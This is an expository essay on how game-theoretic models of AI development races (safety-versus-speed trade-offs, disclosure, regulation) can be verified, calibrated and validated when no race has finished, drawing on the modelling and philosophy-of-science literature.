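# Validating AI race models when no such race has been run to its end

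## What AI race models are and why they are hard to test

An AI race model is a formal model in which competitors, usually laboratories or states, choose how fast and how safely to develop a powerful AI system. The first or leading developer gains a prize. Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, and political scientists have their own literature on arms races. AI race models add a danger from the research itself. A competitor can move faster by taking less care, and if something goes wrong, the damage may also reach competitors that were careful. Modellers use this set-up to ask whether more competitors would make the outcome worse, whether laboratories should reveal their progress, and when regulation would help.

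No AI race has finished, so there are no real outcomes to compare with the models' main outputs, especially the probability that a race ends in disaster. Two of the best-known models show where this difficulty arises.

### A race with one choice of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model on which much of the later work builds. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

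Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Since giving up all safety adds at most one point to a team's score, μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then pick the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The team also faces extra danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals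 the loss when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls to zero once μ reaches en.

If every team can see every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and how safe it can be depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader keeps safety s, the runner-up can draw level only by dropping its own safety to s − Δ. Doing so is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while standing aside is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stands aside as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, so a wider lead lets the leader be more cautious.

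With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give a zero probability of disaster when teams don't know even their own capabilities, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when all capabilities are public. With five teams, the probabilities are 60, 67 and 67 percent. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information generally makes the race more dangerous, but found that public information can be safer than private when enmity and μ are both low.

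That lesson depends on how closely a race follows the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the rule with a formula that allows for luck. In their model, if two states reach performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a lead decides who wins. A lead of half a point gives a 62 percent chance of winning at m = 1 and a 99 percent chance at m = 10. The rule in *Racing to the Precipice* is the limit in which m grows without bound. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. The advice on whether rivals should show each other their progress therefore reverses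 depending on the value of m, which could be measured directly only from finished races.

### A race over many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a different kind of race. Two developers need W rounds of work to reach "AI supremacy" in some domain, and in every round each of them plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c, while UNSAFE costs nothing and moves the developer v times as fast (the paper's symbol is s). Each round pays a small market benefit b, which the developers share in proportion to speed, and the first to finish takes a large prize B. A developer that never plays SAFE has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out all its gains, and this probability falls in proportion to how often a developer plays SAFE. In each round, others may also discover the unsafe conduct, with probability p_fo, in which case the developer earns nothing that round.

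Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating an equilibrium, and they record which behaviour prevails in the long run. Some players are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others start safe and then repeat their opponent's last move.

When the prize is near, so that B/W is much larger than b, the result reduces to two thresholds for p_r. Two safe developers split the prize over W rounds, so each averages B/2W a round. Two unsafe developers finish v times sooner but keep their gains only with probability 1 − p_r, so each averages (1 − p_r)vB/2W. Both are therefore better off if both are safe when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/v. The threshold is higher when developers copy whichever conduct does better, because a safe developer who meets an unsafe one gets none of the prize, while the unsafe one gets all of it unless it suffers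 a setback. If the two kinds of opponent are equally likely, safe conduct does better only when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(3v).

Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone. In this zone, everyone would gain from safety, but the population still drifts toward unsafe conduct. For v = 1.5, the zone covers setback probabilities from 33 to 78 percent. Regulation helps inside the zone. Above it, developers choose safety without regulation. Below it, speed is better for everybody, at least by the model's measure of welfare, so a rule against unsafe work does harm.

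If the prize is very far off, developers depend on the income from each round, and most of them stay safe. For a range of low risks, Han and colleagues would then have regulators encourage risk-taking instead. Their near case has 100 rounds and their distant case a million, with the prize (B) set at 10,000 and the income per round (b) at 4. These settings are illustrative, and nobody knows which case is closer to a real laboratory's situation.

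Who competes with whom also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the always-safe and always-unsafe players on networks in which a few developers have many rivals and most have few. Unsafe conduct fell markedly in almost all settings, which reduced the need for regulation. Almost nothing changed on a regular grid, where every developer has the same number of rivals.

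Han and colleagues say they turned to theory because there is "no easy access to data describing this AI race". They appeal to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are hard to predict until people have developed and adopted it widely. Cimpeanu and colleagues give the same reason. It is a fair reason to build a model, but the same missing data are needed to test it. Seven years after the first paper, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, still describe direct empirical evidence on the question as limited.

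### What nearly every race model needs

The two models are different, but they need much the same inputs, as does a more recent one. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each change speed at any moment, while a safety threshold (the state of alignment research, for example) advances at a steady pace. Danger begins when the more capable firm passes the threshold. The race has no finish line, and a firm earns more the more it has advanced and the less its rival has.

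| Quantity | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the prize | 1 for the winner, 1 − e for the losers | B at the end, b in each round | Continuing profit that grows with a firm's own capability |
| How strongly a lead decides the winner | Completely | Completely: first to finish takes B, ties share it | No final winner; a lead raises profit while it lasts |
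| Speed gained by cutting safety | One point of score per unit of safety | v times the safe speed | Any speed up to a maximum, whatever the safety threshold |
| Hazard | 1 − s, shared by all | Up to p_r, borne by the unsafe developer | Rises with distance above the threshold, ends both firms' profits |
| What rivals can see | Nothing, own capability, or everything | The other player's last move | Everything, or capabilities after a fixed delay |

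The entries in the last row lead to opposite advice on whether a regulator should make laboratories disclose their internal models. Armstrong and colleagues find that more information makes disaster more likely in most of the cases they examine. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities until release makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The mathematics is sound in both papers, so the disagreement is about which set of assumptions is closer to the real competition.

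*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts numbers to the five quantities in a calibrated takeoff model. This does not settle the matter, because the inputs are assumptions, judgments from a published scenario, and values fitted to them.

### What has happened and what has not

Some of what these models describe is happening in public. Since 2022, a small number of laboratories have competed to release the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat companies as already racing. They cite Google founder Sergey Brin, who pushed the company's AI team towards 60-hour weeks as a requirement for winning.

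AI companies have also shown signs of wanting restraint. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival firms voiced support. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, though Gan notes that it does not limit the speed of development.

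All this is good evidence that the firms watch one another and that their leaders think rivalry limits what they can do alone. It is poor evidence about the trade-off between safety and speed that is central to the models, because we cannot tell from a call for restraint how much safety a laboratory has given up or how much speed it gained in return. The speakers also have a stake in the outcome. Critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the firms already in front.

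No AI race has finished, and no laboratory has yet won the lasting advantage that goes to the winner in *Racing to the Precipice*. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", as reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, but he was warning of something still to come. The model by Abraham and colleagues also ends with a winner, as exactly one country develops artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks). The competition so far looks more like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no final winner, though a race that will one day have a winner could look the same at this stage.

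No catastrophe of the kind in the models, which reduces every competitor's payoff to zero, has occurred either. The years without one are some evidence that the hazard is low. But if danger begins only above a certain level of capability, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, then years below that level would pass without catastrophe no matter how steeply the danger rises above it.

Another difficulty is that the racers so far are companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states building a military technology. Abraham and colleagues begin with companies but then assume that countries guide the choice between speed and caution. Governments have intervened, through measures such as export controls and investment restrictions, but no two have openly run rival frontier programmes. A model of a race between states therefore cannot yet be compared with how real players behave.

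Even a finished race would provide only limited evidence for testing these models. A model that puts the probability of disaster at 42 percent is compatible with both a disaster and a safe arrival, and there may be only one race to observe. Some models also allow more than one course of events from the same starting point. Fudenberg and Koh show that at intermediate levels of hazard, all-out racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, so observing either one would not refute the model or reveal much about the hazard the firms face.

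Other evidence is available. Earlier technology races did end, and there are records of how far ahead present-day laboratories were and for how long. A modeller can run a race model from a past date and compare the output with what happened next, or publish predictions before the events. Researchers have also begun to run the SAFE/UNSAFE game with real players. Fernández Domingos and Han used human volunteers, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used language models. Each of these tests can check an assumption or an intermediate prediction of a race model, but none directly tests what the model predicts about how the race ends. Which of them can distinguish a good race model from a bad one, and how much should a model that passes them change anyone's forecast or decision?

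## What it means to validate a model, and what makes one useful for decisions

A race model can be wrong because the program contains a mistake, a parameter has the wrong value, or real competitors do not behave as the equations assume. Each kind of error needs a different check, and modellers do not always use the same names for these checks.

### One small model, four checks

In the two-team version of *Racing to the Precipice* with public capabilities, the leader's safety level is s = Δ/e (its lead divided by enmity), up to a maximum of 1, and the probability of disaster is 1 − s.

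Verification means checking that the program does what the modeller meant. Suppose the program draws two capabilities at random between 0 and 2, applies the rule with e = 1, and counts the disasters. The correct answer can be worked out by hand. The lead Δ has probability density 1 − Δ/2, so the probability of disaster is the integral of (1 − Δ)(1 − Δ/2) from 0 to 1, which is 5/12, or 42 percent. If the modeller left out the cap on s, the program would return 33 percent, which looks just as plausible. A program that returns 42 percent is probably free of such slips, but the result is not evidence that the model describes any real laboratory.

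Calibration means choosing a value for e. Suppose someone could measure leads in the model's units, and measured s as the share of planned safety tests that a laboratory completes before a release. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that in ten past releases the leader was ahead by about 0.3 and completed about 60 percent of its tests. The model matches these releases if e = 0.5. This match isn't evidence for the model, because the modeller chose e to produce it.

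Validation tests whether the model is accurate enough for a stated use, on evidence that the modeller did not use to build or calibrate it. With e = 0.5, the model predicts that a leader 0.4 ahead will complete 80 percent of its tests, and one 0.1 ahead will complete 20 percent. If leaders with those leads complete 75 and 30 percent for the next two releases, the model may be good enough to forecast when competition will reduce testing. If they complete 60 percent both times, the model has failed, because testing did not depend on the lead.

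The tester must also decide what counts as a pass, which is easy to get wrong. The US National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) describes a simulation of which parts of a tank a new weapon would damage. Air Force evaluators checked whether the simulation had given a high probability of damage to the parts that the weapon did damage. They did not check its predictions for the undamaged parts, so a simulation that predicted damage everywhere would have scored well. Similarly, a race model that always predicts that laboratories will cut corners would pass any test made up only of releases in which they did.

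Confirmation is the support a model gains from passing a test, and it comes in degrees. Even if laboratories with longer leads did test more, as the model predicts, there could be other explanations. For example, those laboratories might also have more money and test more for that reason. Neither this finding nor any number of ordinary releases could test the model's other assumption, that a leader with a safety level of 60 percent causes a disaster 40 percent of the time.

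### Why success cannot prove a model true

The best-known argument against claims that a model has been proven true comes from geology. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) is about models that agencies used for public decisions, such as whether a site in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste. Oreskes and her colleagues use "verification" to mean showing that a model is true, which is a stronger sense than programmers give it. (They call comparison with an exact solution "bench-marking".) They argue that one can verify a claim in this sense only in a closed system, where everything that could affect the result is specified and known.

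Their example is the promise "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker goes out because the speaker's mother has died. The promise looks false to someone who doesn't know the reason, but it was incomplete, because it left out something that could matter. Models of nature are always incomplete in this way. Their inputs are partly unknown, they average over fine detail, and the measurements used to check them rest on further assumptions.

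When such a model fails a test, it may be hard to tell which assumption is wrong. A pass is even harder to interpret, because different models can give the same output and two errors can cancel out. In the race example, doubling both the lead and the enmity leaves the safety level unchanged, so a modeller whose estimates of both were twice the true values would still see a perfect fit. Whether data can single out one set of values is the problem of identification. Concluding that a model is true because its prediction came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone who says "If it rains, I will stay home and revise the paper" may also do so on a sunny day, so finding them at home revising doesn't prove that it is raining.

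Oreskes and colleagues also doubt the common remedy of calibrating a model on half of the data and testing it on the other half. In practice the model usually fits the second half poorly, so the modeller adjusts the parameters again, and the test data become calibration data. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists checked a model's past forecasts and found that none had been accurate. Typically, either the modeller had misunderstood the system or the system had changed.

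They would rather drop the word "validation" for model results, because it encourages modellers to claim success. The dispute is old. Rykiel (1996) surveyed ecology and found that some writers considered validation essential, others considered it impossible, and others thought a model could only be shown to be invalid. Part of the disagreement is over words, since a modeller who tests a model's accuracy for a stated use is not claiming to establish that it is true.

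The logical point holds whatever we call the test, but it applies to every scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge. Weather models are open to the same objection, yet forecasters have compared them with the weather on thousands of days. Race models are much harder to test because of the situation they describe.

### When a situation allows a predictive model to be tested

The 1992 RAND report *Is It You or Your Model Talking?*, by James Hodges and James Dewar, gives four conditions that a situation must meet before anyone can validate a predictive model of it. People must be able to observe and measure the situation, its structure must stay constant over time, that structure must also stay constant when conditions the model leaves out vary, and there must be enough data for predictive tests.

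The AI race only partly meets the condition of observability. Anyone can see releases, prices and benchmark scores, but outsiders have a much harder time seeing how much testing a laboratory skipped to release a month earlier, and laboratories have reasons not to disclose this. No one can yet measure how often disaster occurs at a given level of care.

An AI race is unlikely to stay constant over time. Governments could take over from the companies, and even if the same companies remain in the race, they may act differently once they think the prize is close.

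Conditions that a race model omits can change its results. This happened when Cimpeanu and colleagues varied who competes with whom, and when Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck. So there are probably other such conditions that nobody has tried.

There is no data on finished races, so a model of how a race ends fails all four conditions, at least for now. A model of something narrower, such as how soon a rival matches a new release, does much better, because releases are public and keep happening, which provides plenty of data.

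*How to keep it adequate* (Troost, Huber and colleagues, 2023) sets out when success with the narrower model carries over to the larger one. The paper covers agent-based simulation, in which a program follows many individual decision-makers, and uses the example of predicting farmers' incomes after the climate has changed. A model's accuracy in past situations is a guide to its accuracy in a new one if the new situation belongs to the same statistical population as the old ones. A situation that follows a regime change, such as a new climate, does not belong to that population.

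Past data can still help us choose between models. Suppose that in one race model laboratories test less when a rival catches up, and in another they do not. The two models predict different things about releases that we can observe, so the data could rule one of them out. But the forecast for the end of the race would then depend on the assumption that laboratories keep behaving the same way when far more is at stake. Troost and colleagues warn against simply taking the error measured on past data as the likely error in the new situation.

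### What an untested model is good for

Military analysts have lived with this problem for decades. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, wrote that the central models of combat were arguably almost entirely unvalidated and that most always would be. By a "bad model" he meant one that is grossly implausible or conflicts with some data, or one that is merely conjectural. He found six legitimate uses for such a model:

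- keeping data in order, or giving people a reason to collect better data;
- running part of an automatic system that people judge by its results;
- supporting an a fortiori argument ("if it holds even here, it holds there");
- helping people to think and form hypotheses;
- illustrating an idea that someone wants to sell;
- training people to behave in a certain way.

A race model could easily be a reason to collect better data, for example on how long laboratories test before each release. It could not run an automatic system in Hodges's sense, because there are no finished races to judge the results against. Using the model to sell an idea is legitimate as long as the case for the idea does not rest on the model.

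The a fortiori argument is the most interesting because it draws a conclusion about the world from a model known to be wrong. A colleague of Hodges used the combat simulation JANUS this way to judge exotic new weapons. Weapons in JANUS work as advertised, which can't be relied on in battle. A weapon that does poorly in JANUS will therefore do poorly in battle too. But a weapon that does well in JANUS may still do poorly in battle, so the simulation can be a reason to reject a weapon but not to buy one.

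A similar argument for regulating AI could start from the model by Han and colleagues, in which a developer that cuts corners bears the whole loss from any setback. Unsafe conduct still spreads in the model's dilemma zone. A real accident could also harm other people, which gives developers less reason to be careful than they have in the model, so the case for regulation should be stronger in reality. This argument works only if none of the model's other errors make the case for regulation look stronger than it is, and at least one does. When the prize is near, a safe developer in the model gets none of it if its rival is unsafe, but a real laboratory in second place still has customers. Real developers may therefore lose less by being careful than those in the model. Hodges adds that rerunning a bad model with different numbers cannot settle such a question unless the numbers are all that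 is wrong with it.

Someone who uses a bad model as an aid to thinking learns only about the model's assumptions, though this may prompt them to learn about the world. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result on disclosure is useful in this way because it identifies decisiveness as worth measuring. Hodges warns that anyone who draws advice from the model needs a different justification. Every policy model he had seen was built by people who hoped to influence decisions.

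### Good enough for what?

Critics of Oreskes and colleagues can reply that a model only needs to be good enough for its purpose, not true. Troost and colleagues call this view the one consensus across disciplines in the validation literature, and the philosopher Wendy Parker has developed it under the name "adequacy for purpose".

Suppose a race model predicts that very powerful AI will arrive in 2029, with a 40 percent risk of disaster without a rule on testing and a 30 percent risk with one. It then arrives in 2034, and the true risks are 20 and 15 percent. The model predicted the date five years too early and its estimates of both risks were twice the true values, but it ranked the two policies correctly. Another model might get the date right and the ranking wrong, because the date depends largely on how quickly chips and algorithms improve, while the ranking depends on how laboratories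 respond to the rule.

Analysts of the Nevada site had proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues were not satisfied with this argument. It leaves open whether the regulations are adequate, and modellers might relax the standard until the model passes. Announcing the purpose and the pass mark in advance would prevent that, but it would not stop someone from choosing an easy purpose.

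We can't check a race model's ranking of policies by waiting, as we can a predicted date, because the ranking compares what happens under a rule with what would have happened without it, and only one of the two will occur. So although ranking policies requires less accuracy than predicting dates, evidence for a ranking is harder to get.

### When better knowledge changes a decision

Analysts at RAND have tried to test models against their intended purpose. In *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, Bigelow and Davis (2003) considered how to judge whether a model suits its purpose when the model or its data are massively uncertain. In *Improving the Analytic Contribution of Advanced Warfighting Experiments*, Lucas, Bankes and Vye (1998) applied the "credible uses" method to Army experiments. This method explicitly links each simulation to the decisions it should support.

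A model or measurement is decision-relevant if it can change which available action one should prefer. Imagine a regulator who can either leave the leading laboratory alone or make it test for six more months. If the regulator does nothing, the risk of disaster is 20 percent. With the extra testing, the risk falls to 10 percent if the laboratory stays ahead, but rises to 40 percent if a careless foreign rival overtakes it in the meantime. If q is the probability that the rival overtakes, the risk with extra testing is 10 + 30q percent, which equals 20 percent when q is one third. The regulator should require the testing only if q is below this threshold, called the switching value.

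Now suppose that a study narrows the range of possible values for q, with every value in the range equally likely.

| Range of q before the study | Range after | Risk with the rule, before and after | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60% | 40 to 60% | 19%, then 25% | Changes from rule to no rule |
| 0 to 60% | 10 to 30% | 19%, then 16% | Rule, before and after |
| 40 to 90% | 60 to 70% | 29.5%, both times | No rule, before and after |

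The study in the last row shrinks the range by four fifths, but it could not have changed the decision, because the range it started from was already entirely above the switching value. With the original range of 0 to 60 percent, learning q exactly would let the regulator choose the better action in every case, and the expected risk would fall from 19 to about 17.2 percent.

The example also shows how a model can be wrong about the level of risk and still give the right advice. Halving all three risks leaves the switching value at one third. But the level of risk does affect the switching value if the delay itself does harm. If the regulator considers six months of lost benefits as bad as three percentage points of risk, the switching value is 23 percent with the original risks and 13 percent with the halved ones.

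Data on past leads could help to estimate q, but not the three risks. If the risk after the rival overtakes is 25 percent instead of 40, the switching value rises to 67 percent. The rule is then the better choice for every q between 0 and 60 percent, so even a perfect measurement of q within that range would not change the decision.

### Labelling the assumptions

A decision can depend on a single assumption, so it helps to know how well each one is supported. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study from Stanford, offers a way to show this. It simulates six AI providers that compete for customers and funding over 40 monthly rounds while an evaluator publishes their benchmark scores. In some runs, language models played the providers, the funders and the regulator, and in others simple rules determined what these actors did.

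Dave and colleagues used the simulation to test what happens when an evaluator keeps its test questions private. They measured the gap between a provider's score on a benchmark and how well its product satisfied the customers who needed the skills that benchmark tests. In the runs with language models, private questions shrank the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. They then rated the 12 assumptions behind this result.

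| Rating | Meaning | Number of assumptions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Fitted to external data | 1 | Private scores appear every three rounds |
| Anchored | Data or literature support the general structure | 2 | Providers' starting capabilities |
| Partly anchored, partly stipulated | Support for the structure but not the exact values | 3 | What different customers need |
| Stipulated | A reasoned choice without direct empirical support | 6 | Which skills each benchmark measures |

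The delay is calibrated to the records of eight laboratories, which typically improved their best score on a benchmark about every three months, but it does not explain the result. When Dave and colleagues kept the delay and made the private questions reward the same skills as the public ones, each benchmark's gap widened in only 40 to 70 percent of runs, and the stable pattern disappeared. The pattern came from differences in the skills rewarded, which the researchers had written by hand.

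In one of several checks, the rule-based and language-model versions agreed on the direction of change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. But both versions calculate scores in the same way, so their agreement does not test the scoring. The National Research Council similarly warns that models can agree because they share untested assumptions.

Dave and colleagues therefore call their simulation a hypothesis generator and say that it does not predict any real market. They had nothing to compare it with, because no real market exists in which only the privacy of the tests changed. Their hypothesis, which others could test on real leaderboards, is that private questions widen the gap when they shift credit towards skills in which providers are already strong.

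By the same standard, *Racing to the Precipice* stipulates its main assumptions, including the uniform spread of capabilities and the one-for-one exchange between safety and speed. Han and colleagues also stipulate the numbers of rounds in their model. These models can still be useful, but a regulator who wants to act on one should first find out which assumptions set the switching value, and whether any of those are calibrated.

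## Why fitting a race model to data does not test it

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a race model with a value for every parameter. In his main scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything, and the probability of catastrophe during that time is 75 percent. If a common rule set the pace for all three, the transition would take 69 months and the probability would be 6 percent.

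The model exactly reproduces the research effort it is meant to explain because Gan chose a parameter to make it fit. A regulator could easily mistake these figures for findings about real laboratories, especially given the exact match.

### How the model works

Gan calls the time between the two milestones the takeoff period. Each laboratory gives a fixed 5 percent of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) to safety research, chooses the share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Compute doubles every six months however it is divided, and better models speed up research. A laboratory that cuts its capability research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore finishes only about four months later, in month 22.

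The catastrophe in the race model is a loss of control over AI, and the hazard is the monthly rate at which it occurs if it has not occurred yet. Using a capable AI model adds hazard every month. Training a stronger one also adds hazard, but the amount depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers both kinds of hazard. A slower laboratory is therefore exposed for more months, but it knows more about safety by the time the most dangerous AI models arrive.

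H is the total hazard over the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39. Gan defines V, the value of a month, as the amount by which H falls when slower research delays the finish by one month. If V is 8.3 percent, a month's delay by all three laboratories reduces H by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

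If there is no catastrophe, every laboratory keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. Finishing early improves the chance of winning, and each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by e^κ. The contest sensitivity, κ, plays much the same role as decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The prize's share of everything at stake is π = Π/(Π + NB), where N is the number of laboratories.

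Suppose that all the laboratories are moving at the same pace and one considers finishing a month sooner. It would gain r, the monthly discount rate, because it would get its payoff earlier. It would also gain κ(N − 1)π/N from the better chance of winning the prize. The cost to it is V/N, because each laboratory's work contributes one Nth of the total hazard. The laboratory has no reason to change its pace when the gain equals the cost, which gives the racing condition:

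V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three laboratories, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. A common rule chosen to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff would reflect all of the hazard but not the contest, since one laboratory wins the prize in any case. Its condition is therefore V = r.

| | Value of a month at the chosen pace | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
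|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins (κ = 0) | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

At 0.06 percent of compute, the common rule nearly stops capability research. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best common pace would take 30 months, with a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

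### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In a worked example with three frontier companies, imaginary risk assessors estimate how long a full-speed takeoff would last and how likely it would be to end in an irreversible AI takeover. The AI Futures Project gives the numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is "highly uncertain" about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

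Gan assumes that a race would take 18 months, so the model does not predict it. The 75 percent probability and the 50 percent research share are also assumptions.

The 69 months are an output of the model, but they depend heavily on how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan fits this number to another judgment in the worked example, that strict risk assessments could cut the probability of takeover to around 40 percent. He treats that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, which he acknowledges is his own modelling assumption. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), he writes that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. If a month of it removed twice as much as the fitted value, the common rule would allow about 2 percent of compute for capability research. By the model's formula for arrival dates,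 takeoff would then last about 40 months instead of 69.

There is a little evidence on how laboratories use their compute. Another companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), compares the model's assumed shares with figures from Anthropic. Safety took about 6 percent of the company's research compute in one week of 2026, close to the 5 percent of all compute that the model assumes. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of the company's compute spending, while the model assumes they account for 45 percent of compute. These figures do not show what share goes to capability research, because the rest of the spending also covers other uses.

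There is no outside evidence for κ. Gan chooses the value at which racing laboratories would put 50 percent of their compute into capability research. His table of inputs shows which numbers are targets, which are assumed and which are fitted, and he says the targets are illustrative.

### What the fitted number absorbs

The model could have matched other research shares just as well, so the match is not evidence for its account of racing. κ would be 0.061 if laboratories put 25 percent of their compute into capability research, and 0.082 if they put in 75 percent.

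At a research share of 50 percent, the value of a month is 8.3 percent. Discounting and each laboratory's disregard for most of the danger it creates together account for only 0.75 percent. Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 percent to the contest because nothing else in the model could explain it. By this calculation, the contest accounts for 94 percent of the difference between the racing condition and the common rule's condition. He points out that the choice of target largely determines this percentage, and that trying other values of π while refitting κ cannot test it.

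Real laboratories may have other reasons to hurry. They earn money from customers before the race ends, which the model's payoff leaves out, and their leaders may believe that a rival would be less careful. If such motives matter, fitting the model counts their effects as effects of the race.

The fitted κ also depends on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. Gan repeats the calibration with the probability of catastrophe at full speed lowered to 25 percent. The value of a month at a 50 percent research share falls to 1.7 percent, which leaves only about 1 percent to attribute to the contest. This implies a κ of about 0.01, so a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by about 1.1 instead of 2.5. Nothing about the market for AI changed between the two calibrations. With less danger, a laboratory has less reason to slow down, so a weaker contest is enough to explain the same speed.

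The assumed danger also affects how much of the risk Gan attributes to the contest. In the 75 percent case, removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, but only 39 percent if he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it adds. The average of these two figures is 65 percent. In the 25 percent case, the average is 44 percent.

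The fit can fail, though. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. The same is true if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because laboratories would then choose to go faster even without a contest. Both conditions are plausible given the estimates Gan cites. Median takeoff times in AI Futures Project forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, and median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers range from 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that his own risk figure should be higher than the survey estimates because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens.

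No one has measured the length of takeoff, the danger or the research share. All three are judgments, so a failed fit shows only that they are inconsistent with one another in this model, and a modeller can restore the fit by changing any of them. A failed fit would be more informative if the three were measured.

The forecast also depends heavily on κ, and nobody knows whether the fitted value, half of it or twice it is closest to the truth. At half the fitted value, racing laboratories put 8 percent of their compute into capability research, takeoff lasts 29.4 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent. At twice the fitted value, they put in 95 percent, takeoff lasts 14.6 months, and the probability is 81 percent. For a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals level with each other, the model's formula gives a 44 percent chance of winning the prize with the low value, 55 percent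 with the fitted one and 75 percent with the high one.

The case with the high κ also shows a weakness in the model. Safety takes the other 5 percent of compute, which leaves none for serving customers. The laboratories can do without customers in the model because it leaves out revenue, but a real company would find it hard to pay for its data centres without them.

### Equal fits, opposite predictions

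Even if we knew the danger, the length of takeoff and the research share, we could not work out κ and π separately, because the racing condition contains only their product. Gan states this, and sets π to 0.5 before fitting κ. The product is then about 0.0375, but other pairs with the same product fit equally well, such as a π of 0.40 with a κ of 0.094, or a π of 0.75 with a κ of 0.050. The prize is smaller and a head start matters more in the first of these pairs than in the second.

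This matters when one laboratory holds back. Gan shows that when laboratories start from the same pace and one slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With three laboratories, the threshold is 3. When π is 0.40, Π/B is 2, so the rivals speed up, and when π is 0.75, Π/B is 9, so they slow down. The baseline is exactly at the threshold, so one laboratory slowing down slightly has almost no effect on its rivals.

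When one laboratory holds back, each of the other two has a better chance of winning. Their contest becomes more like a duel, in which a given head start adds more to the probability of winning, and this encourages them to go faster. But they also have more to lose from a catastrophe, which encourages them to slow down. The second effect is stronger when the prize is large.

The table compares the two pairs with the baseline. Gan reports the baseline results for a laboratory that nearly stops. The other responses to restraint and their risks are approximate calculations from his equations and published values, and do not appear in his paper.

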